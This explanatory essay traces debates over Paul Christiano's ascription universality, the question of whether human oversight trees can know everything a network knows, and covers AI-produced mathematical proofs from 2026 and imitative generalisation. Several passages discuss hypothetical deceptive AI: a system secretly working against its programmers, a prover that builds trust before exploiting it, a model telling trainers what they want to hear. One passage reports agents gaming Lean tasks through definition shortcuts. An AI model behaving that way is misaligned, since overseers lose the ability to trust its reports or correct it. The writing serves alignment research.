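A tree that dominates C can still lose to it occasionally. When a commenter asked how C might trick the tree, Christiano gave the example of a C that proposes a computer design with a backdoor through which an attacker could take over. If the backdoor would work, a tree that dominates C knows about it. C could still succeed by relying on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that happens to be true. But we would have no reason to expect this beforehand, and Christiano thought that was good enough, since we work on AI safety because we do expect something bad to happen.

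If someone tests a million programs that guess and keeps the few that guess well, those programs may continue to do well for a reason other than luck. Christiano addressed this by applying the definition to the whole process, including the selection.

He illustrated this with an image classifier. C starts with a set of labelled images, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. We might ascribe to C the belief that the new image contains a particular curve that is typical of images labelled "dog". Nobody has explained why the curve matters, but we have good reason to trust the belief because the program behind it has worked on many other images. If we trust a heuristic because of its record, the tree has to know everything the heuristic implies about the image, even if the heuristic is opaque.

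The retinal photographs show how demanding this definition is. A tree of ophthalmologists who see only the photograph would put the chance that the patient is male at around 0.5. If the network's estimate were 0.95, anyone who had seen both track records would choose a probability much closer to 0.95, so the tree doesn't dominate the network.

If the tree has access to the network, it can fix this particular failure with little work by checking the network's record and copying its output. But the condition covers every quantity X. A reasonable method may also ascribe beliefs to the network about the vessels, the optic disc or a disease that affects both, and copying the word "male" doesn't convey those beliefs.

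### Deduction and physical models

To see whether a tree could meet this standard, Christiano considered four kinds of computation. In the first three, C searches for a program that correctly answers past questions, then uses that program to answer new ones. He assumed the tree can also see the past questions.

The program might work by deduction from axioms. Christiano's examples include the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The tree can follow the deductions, see how well the axioms account for the record, and apply Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence.

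Suppose that if the axiom is true, Bob lies in 80% of the hands in which his eyes twitch, and if it is false, he lies in 50% of them. The tree starts by giving the axiom a 1% chance. If Bob was lying in 16 of the first 20 hands with a twitch, that record is about 47 times as likely if the axiom is true (0.8^16 × 0.2^4 / 0.5^20), so the axiom's probability rises to about 32%. If the next 20 such hands go the same way, it rises to about 96%. The tree can then use the axiom to reach the program's conclusions itself, even though nobody has explained why Bob twitches.

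This works as long as the axioms are about things that people have concepts for, like eyes and lies. Christiano noted that a program could also make deductions with alien concepts, and then the people in the tree would first have to find out what those concepts refer to.

The same difficulty arises when the program is a physical model that answers a question by simulating the situation. The tree can test the simulation against the record, as it tested the axiom. Christiano imagined a simulation that follows every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. A reasonable method might ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this program, but the program represents only atoms. To learn whether Alice is angry, someone needs a way to infer her mood from the positions of atoms.

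Christiano called a proposed link of this kind a "bridging" hypothesis. One might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice's hand. The tree could search through many such hypotheses and test them against what people already know. The cluster should stay attached to an arm, and if a witness saw Alice open the door at nine o'clock, it should be at the door handle then. A hypothesis that fits many such facts gains probability, just as the axiom about Bob did.

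Christiano hoped that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because the simulation had to account for high-level facts in the record and so must already encode part of the link between atoms and people. This seems plausible for the kinds of facts that the record contains, but less convincing for others. If all the past questions were about the temperature of the room, a simulation could answer them perfectly without any link between its atoms and moods, and the record couldn't be used to test a hypothesis about Alice's anger.

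### A table without labels

Christiano expected that many methods of reasoning work well but are unlike anything people do, and he invented a program that uses one such method to test whether a tree could handle it. The program always answers the same kind of question, such as how likely the stock market is to rise today. It builds a square table of numbers in which each row, and the matching column, stands for some yes-or-no property of the world. The entry in row i and column j serves as the probability that properties i and j both hold. The table must meet certain constraints. For instance, if one property implies another, the probability of both must equal the probability of the first. Among the tables that meet these constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the entries, and outputs the entry for the market.

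A table with three rows is small enough to work out by hand. Let the first row stand for something we know to be true, the second for a cut in interest rates, with probability p, and the third for a rise in the market, with probability q. If r is the probability of both, the rows are (1, p, q), (p, p, r) and (q, r, q), and the determinant is

p(1 − p)q(1 − q) − (r − pq)².

If the two events are unconnected, the determinant is largest when p and q are 1/2 and r is 1/4, as for two separate coin flips. If a cut would certainly make the market rise, then r must equal p, and the determinant becomes p(q − p)(1 − q). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which gives a cut a probability of 1/3 and a rise a probability of 2/3. The program's result is sensible, although none of its steps looks like an argument about interest rates.

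This small table has labels, but a program found by search might have thousands of rows, and nobody would know what they stand for.

There is a mathematical argument for why such a table should tend to contain accurate beliefs, but Christiano didn't think the tree could rely on it. The argument may be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow may be much longer than the program. He also didn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument for it. So the tree has to learn from the program's success. It can easily learn that the program predicts the market well, but it is hard to learn what the other entries mean and whether to trust them.

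Here the tree would again search for a bridging hypothesis, this time a set of labels for the rows. Christiano thinks it might settle on the right labels because they allow a simpler explanation. Without labels, the tree has to accept the program's constraints as a long list of unexplained rules, and the program's predictive success as a separate fact. With the right labels, one claim about the world could explain both the constraints and the success.

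Suppose every extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its starting probability. If the list of rules takes 60 bits and the claim of good predictions takes 50, the unlabelled account takes 110. A labelled account that takes 80 bits starts out 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable. These figures are made up, and the comparison could go the other way. If labelling thousands of rows brings the labelled account to 140 bits, the tree will favour the unlabelled one, so it will learn that the program works but never learn what the rows mean.

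Christiano hoped that the labelled account would be simpler exactly when we would, on reflection, believe it. He called the discussion "pretty speculative" and had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to such a case. Delavari and colleagues did something similar by hand when they looked for differences between male and female retinas that people could name. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and two co-authors later called the problem ontology identification and treated it as a crucial part of getting a model to report what it knows.

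### Programs that design other programs

A computation can be trustworthy without a long record. People often trust code they have written after only a little testing, because they know why it should work. Similarly, a trained agent may start with strategies that did well in training, then use what it has learned to invent new ones that it has hardly tested. In Christiano's fourth case, C contains a process f that designs a new way of reasoning, g.

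We trust g because we trust f and f has good reasons to expect g to work. If the tree already dominates f, it knows those reasons. It can then approach g as a new instance of the same problem, with f's knowledge added to its own. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case. But the argument requires the tree to dominate f first, and f may itself be a program that a search selected because it works. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

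### Whose viewpoint?

The definition compares two systems from a particular viewpoint, E, so a tree can dominate C from one person's viewpoint but not from another's. If we know a fact that the tree doesn't, we won't rely on the tree's answer to at least one question. Christiano's example was debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debate that he judges may be universal from his viewpoint, but one that Alice judges can't be unless he believes that she knows everything he knows.

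A commenter asked what happens if X is a random number that we have just thought of. The tree can't know it, so the condition fails for a reason unrelated to the network. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once we have heard the tree's estimate of X, further information about the two systems' beliefs shouldn't change our estimate. Christiano found a counterexample. Suppose X is the amount of money in one of two boxes, and only we know that it is the second box. The tree and the network both know that the first box contains $10 and the second $20, so the tree's estimate of X is $15. If we then hear what they believe about each box, we change our estimate to $20. The suggested condition fails, although the tree knows everything that the network does.

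This causes more trouble for the low-bandwidth version of the tree, whose members lose skills such as translating French because they see only small inputs. The tree is not universal from the viewpoint of someone who still has those skills. Christiano suggested judging it from an equally impoverished viewpoint, but he saw that this risked begging the question, because somebody has to decide whether that viewpoint is good enough.

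A commenter objected that the sensible default is to trust such a viewpoint less than one's own. Christiano replied that people should be fairly happy to learn that they would expect an AI system to turn out well if they knew little chemistry. The system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought that, overall, people should expect it to be safe. This is reassuring only if the missing knowledge has little to do with the danger. For example, a tree without knowledge of French would be poorly suited to overseeing a model that translates French treaties.

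Christiano considered the dependence on E a flaw. He would have preferred a definition based on justified belief, but philosophers had worked on that notion for a long time without developing it as far as he needed.

Philosophers have also studied conditions much like Christiano's. The best-known, Reflection, tells us to adopt an expert's opinions once we know what they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that we can't follow it if we think the expert may be unsure of being the expert. A tree in which nobody sees the whole could easily be unsure of its own estimates. Suppose it puts the chance of a fracture at 0.8, but gives only a 70% chance that its own estimate is above one half. Once we hear the 0.8, we know that the estimate is above one half, so we know more about that question than the tree does. Christiano had already warned that his condition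 becomes tricky when X concerns the behaviour of the systems themselves.

Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition, Total Trust, under which learning that the expert's estimate is at least some number should make ours at least that number too. They prove that this is equivalent to preferring to use the expert's opinions instead of our own for any decision, which we can sensibly do even if the expert has doubts. But Total Trust compares the expert with us, and a version for oversight would also have to hold after we had heard from the network.

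Another way to avoid the outside viewpoint is to let a system judge its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies hypothetical programs that estimate mathematical quantities from whatever arguments they are given. For example, such a program might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information, each digit averages 4.5, so a good estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true total, 78. The principle is that the program should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it sees the first proof, for instance, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90.

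This resembles the dominance condition, but it has proved hard to turn into a usable test. A program could meet the requirement by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the errors to average out over many problems. For one class of problems, they proved that computing an estimate of a simple form that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. These results are about formal mathematics, where everyone agrees on what the symbols mean, but a tree trying to label the rows of a table can't rely on such agreement.

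### Which ascriptions are reasonable?

Christiano called his account of reasonable ascription the most informal part of the definition. His guiding idea was that the method for ascribing knowledge to a system shouldn't itself do the hard work of producing that knowledge. With a suitable codebook, anyone could read tomorrow's share prices from a stopped clock, but the knowledge would be in the codebook.

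When asked whether a program that adds numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, he replied that it didn't matter, and that people could also ascribe beliefs to it about which operations will please God. Arbitrary beliefs are easy to dominate because we have no reason to trust them. C is hard to dominate only if real work has made its beliefs accurate.

That deals with the silly cases, but Alice and Bob's room is harder. If the step from atoms to Alice's anger counts as hard work, the simulation has no belief about her anger and the tree has nothing to match. If it doesn't count, the tree has to work out how to get from the atoms to her anger. Christiano acknowledged that his definition was fuzzy here and assumed that some reasonable method would ascribe the beliefs. So the definition is vaguest in the cases where it matters most whether people can recover what a network has learned.

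Another commenter doubted that anyone can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs. He had argued earlier that behaviour doesn't determine an agent's preferences, even if we favour simple explanations, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and mistakes. He thought the same was true of beliefs, so whoever interprets the system is really deciding what it believes. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano wrote that he wasn't assuming "any fact of the matter" about what a system believes. If several interpretations of the chess program are reasonable, the tree has to dominate the beliefs under each of them. This answers the objection well, but it makes the definition depend even more on which interpretations count as "reasonable".

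A later result shows what goes wrong if developers rely on behaviour alone. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. An honest system reports the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, while another system predicts what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, both systems get perfect scores, and their answers differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may produce either of them. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, in a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the engineer's answers.

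They also assume that the people and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, so the result holds even when no translation between their descriptions is needed. The result doesn't refute Christiano's definition, which never relies on C answering honestly. But it does mean that an overseer can't expect to learn what C knows just by rewarding C for answers that look right, and needs some other access to C.

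Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a case in which even full access to a system isn't enough to reveal the plan behind its outputs. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), he starts with a system that secretly works against its programmers. Someone who could see its internal reasoning would find the plan. He then replaces the system with a huge table that lists the output it would give for each input. The outputs are just as harmful, yet the table contains no reasoning to find. Hubinger didn't expect anyone to build such a table deliberately, but he thought distillation might produce something similar if a powerful system did the planning and the model it trained stored only the results.

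Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, but replied that the overseer has to dominate the process that produced it. This fits the image classifier, where C includes the search as well as the program that the search finds. Hubinger pointed out that, in practice, even if researchers learned to read everything inside a finished network, they might still need to understand its training in the same detail.

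### Perfect search and real training

Christiano divided the question of whether any tree is universal into two parts. In the idealised versions, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C, and any search is done perfectly. One candidate is a debate between perfect debaters. Another is max-HCH, a version of HCH with perfect optimisation. In a third, a perfect search finds the most informative note for the question, and a tree of people then uses the note to answer it. The note can be about as long as the description of C.

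The third candidate shows how much perfect search contributes. A tree of people who know nothing about sex differences in retinas would have to discover those differences, but a perfect search could immediately find the best possible note on the subject. The people would still have to recognise it as the best and understand it.

Christiano didn't think any of these versions would be universal unless the people in the tree saw only a restricted set of inputs. The set would have to be small enough for them to handle sensibly, yet rich enough for the tree to remain universal. Even then, he thought the tree might need further protection.

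No developer has a perfect search, so in the practical versions the overseer gets C itself as a hint. Debaters could train alongside the network, share its weights and internal activity, and refer to individual training examples. An overseer in max-HCH could look up entries in the training data. An HCH tree could use interpretability tools (methods for finding out what happens inside a network) to relate the network's behaviour to its training data.

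Christiano expected a practical version to be universal only if its idealised counterpart was, and if sharing weights or inspecting the network was powerful enough to replace the perfect search, including the search for bridging hypotheses. He thought none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms", and he didn't yet know what those would be. He kept focusing on the idealised versions because he wanted to understand what universality requires before dealing with the limits of real algorithms.

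## 2019: The dispute over Ramanujan's intuition

Soon after Christiano published his definition, Alex Zhu, another participant in these forum discussions, tested it using the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Ramanujan, who died in 1920 aged 32, compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and credited his insight to his family goddess. Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasons the way Ramanujan did.

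If HCH is ascription universal, it must dominate this theorem-prover, meaning that we would still rely on the tree's beliefs after hearing the prover's. Zhu thought that people who spell out their reasoning in words can check Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have now confirmed nearly all of them. But he had no intuition for why such reasoning could reproduce the insights that led to the results, and he knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. He therefore doubted that HCH is universal. His argument works only if dominating the prover requires reproducing its insights, and Zhu acknowledged that he might be wrong about this.

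Some evidence suggests that checking results leaves something out. Ramanujan's writings mention in passing that certain findings have "simple properties" or "similar outputs". Mathematicians studied the notebooks for decades before researchers discovered, as late as 2011 and 2012, that such remarks were deep results in number theory.

### The houses on the street

Zhu's main example is a puzzle that a friend put to Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The task is to find n and x for a street of 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that gives every solution for streets of any length. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, "the answer came to my mind".

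A commenter argued that this was less mysterious than it sounds. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This has the form a² − 2b² = 1, a famous equation named after the mathematician John Pell. Any solution makes a/b very close to the square root of 2, and the standard way to find such fractions is the continued fraction

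√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...))).

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The last one gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the house number x is 204.

The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and would then immediately think of continued fractions, especially if they had worked with them as much as Ramanujan had. In another famous story, Ramanujan told a visitor that 1729, the number of the visitor's taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, pointed out that Ramanujan had already recorded this fact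 in one of those notebooks. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. The commenter concluded that anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

This makes Ramanujan a poor example of an insight that nobody can explain, but most of Zhu's problem remains unsolved. Thousands of hours of practice give people and neural networks skills they can't put into words. A tree can use a human mathematician's skill if that mathematician answers the questions at its nodes. But a prover trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime may recognise patterns that no available person recognises, as the retinal network does with photographs.

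### The cost of taking a network apart

Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to find out how and why the theorem-prover works and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but wondered why Christiano expected it to be quick. Christiano had assumed that universality requires only a small increase in resources. On this assumption, if HCH with a budget of N could simulate a computation, HCH with a budget of kN should dominate it, where k is a fixed number.

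Suppose k is 10 and N, the number of consultations needed to simulate the prover, is a million. The tree then has ten million consultations to learn everything the prover has learned. If the number needed for reverse engineering grows with the square of N, the tree needs a trillion, which is 100,000 times as many as it has. For a prover ten times as large, it needs a million times as many as it has, so no fixed k is enough. Dai thought the number could grow faster than any power of N, because the tree might have to disentangle convoluted algorithms and invent new theories to explain why they work. For example, the prover might use a rough method of handling logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as whether a very large number is prime. To understand how the prover selects what to try next, the tree might first need a good theory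 of logical uncertainty, and nobody has a complete one.

The budget may be more generous than this suggests. Christiano's definition applies to the whole process that produces a network, including its training. Training the retinal network involved running it on nearly 1.8 million photographs, so a budget that covers the training is over a million times as large as one that covers a single prediction. But we can't infer from this how the effort needed for understanding grows.

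Another commenter suggested a fallback for Filtered-HCH, a version of the tree that rejects problematic computations. It could treat any computation it can't understand within kN steps as problematic. The commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for this weaker version. The fallback would be safer, but it would reject a prover like Ramanujan even if all its theorems were true. Developers who accept systems they can't understand would get better results, which is also the drawback of refusing to reward actions whose reasons the overseer can't follow.

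### Programming by small nudges

Dai's other point applies even if the tree has the resources to understand the network. If the overseer understands everything the model does at every step of gradient descent, Dai argued, then the overseer is essentially programming the model by hand, one small change at a time. That is a strange way to write a program, because someone who understood what the weights should do could probably set them much more efficiently by ordinary programming.

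In March 2019, Dai asked in a separate post what was wrong with this comparison, because it seemed to imply that the whole plan was uncompetitive. If amplification is a highly restricted form of programming by hand, it probably can't compete with less restricted forms, such as AI systems designing and programming more advanced ones. Even those presumably can't compete with machine learning that has no safety restrictions, or else safe methods wouldn't have to match machine learning to be competitive.

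Christiano replied with the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a program takes the floor areas and prices of 500 houses and finds that each extra square metre adds £3,000 to the price. Finding the best line by hand would be slow, but anyone who has the data and can see the line probably knows everything the regression learned. So an overseer can let a program do the searching and still understand the result. The overseer must know the facts the model has learned, but not how every part of it works.

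This answers the comparison as Dai put it, since a person can know everything a model knows without being as good as gradient descent at finding the weights. It less clearly addresses how much work reverse engineering takes. The line has one slope, and everyone knows what the slope refers to, but the retinal network has 22 million weights, and people have learned only a small part of what they contain.

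### Using an intuition because it works

Christiano did not accept that the tree has to reproduce Ramanujan's reasoning. He said a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". Suppose a process P has stated many theorems and people have proved each one. The tree can ask as a subquestion whether P's past statements were true and, if they were, trust its next one. It could similarly trust the rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies without having an explanation for it.

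The tree has to do more only when the intuition reflects further facts that the same record can't confirm. Suppose P proves that a cipher resists one type of attack. The patterns that led P to the proof may also indicate that a different attack would break the cipher. Someone who checks the proof can confirm it but will learn nothing about the other attack. To dominate P, the tree has to know about that attack too.

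Dai asked whether the overseer could reverse engineer the model only far enough to make sure it isn't doing anything malign. Christiano said no, because the requirement covers whatever facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to harm. He thought this was one of the most important places to tighten his definition. For the hard cases, he referred Dai to the simulated atoms and the unlabelled table in his original post.

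### What a thousand successes prove

Christiano said the tree could also rely on P for statements that nobody can check, if the hypothesis "P is always right" starts out more probable than "P is right only where I can check".

Suppose that the tree gives the first hypothesis a probability of 2% and the second 1%. It gives the remaining 97% to the possibility that P is an ordinary guesser that gets each statement right nine times out of ten. P then makes 1,000 statements that the tree can check, and all of them are true. An ordinary guesser would manage this with a probability of 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so the tree can forget about that possibility. But the other two hypotheses both predicted 1,000 successes with certainty, so

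(odds after checking) = (odds before checking) × 1^1000 / 1^1000.

The odds are still 2 to 1, so the tree now gives a 67% probability that P is always right and a 33% probability that P is right only where the tree can check. A million more successes would not change these figures.

Dai objected that the second hypothesis could have a probability of almost 50%, which doesn't seem safe, especially if the tree has to rely on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. It seems to be the worst case that Christiano's condition allows, since the first hypothesis would still be more probable at 51 to 49.

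The right figure depends on the starting odds. If each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its probability, and "only where I can check" takes 20 extra bits, the bad hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable than the good one. A tree that relies on 100 independent processes would then have about a 0.01% chance that at least one is bad. If each process instead had a 1% chance of being bad, that figure would be 63%. If developers trained a system by rewarding answers that passed their checks, it seems wrong to treat "right where we can check" as an odd hypothesis that needs many extra bits, because the training selected for exactly that.

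New ways of checking would help. If P is right only half the time outside the old checks, ten successes on statements that nobody could check before would improve the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

Christiano also replied that a process that is right only where people can check is probably not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic if P has aims of its own and states truths to earn trust that it will later exploit. This third hypothesis also predicts a perfect record, and it predicts success on the new checks until P has more to gain from stating a falsehood. The tree needs information about what happens inside P to rule this hypothesis out.

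### What computers have checked in the proofs of 2026

In mathematics, nobody has to rely on a prover's track record if the prover supplies a proof that a computer can check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains how the program Lean checks such proofs. The user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof. Lean turns the proof into a single program, and a small trusted part of Lean, called the kernel, checks this program against a few rules of logic. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, and the check doesn't depend on how anyone thought of the proof.

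In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems. No one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model found the arguments and then wrote a Lean proof of each result. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 families of related results according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

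About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a checking system he helped build found mistakes in 11 of the preprints.

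A result can join the formalised group only if Lean accepts a proof of it, so this group would have a perfect record even if the model were often wrong. The formalised results therefore can't be treated like P's 1,000 successes, as a reason to trust the other results the same model wrote. To estimate how reliable the model is, people would need to know how often it fails. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, as Infobae also reports.

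Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that completed 71 Lean tasks, 34 of them by exploiting a shortcut in a definition instead of giving a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for containing a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder, but a person still has to read the definitions.

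Even if the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, using the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When a user asked OpenAI's chatbot to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

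Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger case. In September, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version is about 230,000 lines long, according to Liu. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. So someone who studies the paper may be learning an argument that Lean never checked.

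These proofs strongly support the half of Zhu's argument that concerns checking. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Checking the lines by hand at ten seconds each would take about 190,000 consultations of 15 minutes. One line can stand for many logical steps, so the real number would be much higher, but HCH has no limit on the number of consultations. This would establish that the formal statement is true, though the people in the tree might have no better idea of how to prove the next conjecture.

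### Has anyone explained how the models found them?

OpenAI published a model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten results in August, but for the October release it gave only shortened summaries for 10 of the 372 families. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, an independent group of mathematicians had asked for all the prompts and the reasoning, and called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

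A full record of the model's reasoning would help by listing the ideas it tried, but it wouldn't show what in the weights made the model try those ideas and not others. Similarly, a record of Ramanujan's thoughts about the house numbers would include the words "continued fraction" but wouldn't explain why he thought of them.

The manuscripts are often hard to learn from. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof doesn't make up for this. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) cites Klowden and Tao's point that readers can't learn from formal correctness alone why a proof works or how it might generalise. But the paper also reports that formalising its theorem led to a simpler statement and several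 new examples, so formalising a proof can improve people's understanding of it.

People have explained some of the results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. OpenAI lists five papers that build on this work, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture. In July, Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. Others verified it within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao then explained it. The members of a tree that had these explanations would know things that no mathematician knew at the start of the year, and could use them on new problems.

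In these cases, people have explained why the results are true. That may be enough for Christiano, who never required the tree to have the prover's ideas first, but it doesn't give the tree the prover's other knowledge or its ability to find the next result. Dividing up the work can add to this ability. Liu and his colleagues built Danus, a system of AI agents that work together like a research group and share the facts they have verified. Using OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, Danus solved a problem in combinatorics in about five days, while GPT-5.5 Pro on its own found no solution. But each agent is a trained network with its own intuitions, whereas a tree of people would have only human intuitions.

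## 2020 to 2022: Searching for what the data teaches in a form people can read

Mathematicians can check a proof whatever produced it, but most of what networks learn from data comes without a proof, and nobody can check some of it even in hindsight. In June 2020, Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* gave the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check the predictions against what she says. To predict well, the model may have formed a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check that picture against her thoughts, and nothing in the model's training leads it to put the picture into words.

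Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it at least once during training, or if the simplest model that outputs things they can check also outputs that information. For instance, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day may also predict the next month, although he calls this kind of transfer "dicey". Everything else is inaccessible. For example, an account holder can check what his bank statement shows, but perhaps not how much money he could actually spend.

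People accept some scientific theories only because those theories have made correct predictions, but theories are usually simple enough for people to learn. Christiano was more worried about neural networks that learn many unexplained patterns.

Developers could ask the model about Alice's thoughts and reward answers that seem plausible and consistent. The model might then learn to give whatever answer its trainer would like best. Christiano thought this policy could be simpler than the honest one. The model needs extra machinery to describe Alice's thoughts, but to please the trainer it only has to substitute a different question that it can already answer.

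Developers also couldn't do without inaccessible information. Christiano compared doing without it to running a company using only experiments on things it can easily measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and would lose to competitors who took these into account.

He didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate would be enough on its own, because a model would eventually learn something that amplification never produces. The people in the question tree haven't learned from the millions of examples that trained the network. A month later, Christiano proposed a way to give them the benefit of those examples.

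### Imitative generalisation

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed searching for a text that would teach people what the data teaches the network. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Her name for it, imitative generalisation, is the usual one.

The text's contents are easy to imagine for some problems. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations predicts the positions of the planets accurately, but nobody can explain their motion. A good text for that world would contain Newton's laws.

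Let z be the text and D a set of examples, each with an input x and a label y. The method looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the examples in D. Prior(z) is how probable people find the text before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for input x if they accepted everything in z. By Bayes' rule, the winning text is the one that people should find most probable after seeing all the data, even though none of them has seen all of it.

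For a set of labelled photographs and a second set without labels, Barnes's version works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of texts and pick the more plausible one. They also judge how likely a label is for a photograph if a given text is true. Two networks learn to predict these judgments.
2. A search program uses the two networks to score texts and looks for the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge samples of those too, and the networks train on the new judgments.
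4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the second set. A final network learns to give the same labels and handles the remaining photographs.

The final network only has to handle photographs from the same pool as its training examples, which is what networks do best. People do the harder job of applying lessons from the first set to the second, and no one has to consider more than one photograph at a time.

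A network that learns directly from the first set also has a kind of prior, because its design and training method favour some patterns over others. But nobody chose these preferences for being sensible. In Barnes's example, every husky in the first set stands on snow, while some in the second set stand on grass. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", because this rule fits the first set as well as a description of the dog does. People would think this an unlikely meaning for the name of a breed, even if they had never heard of huskies.

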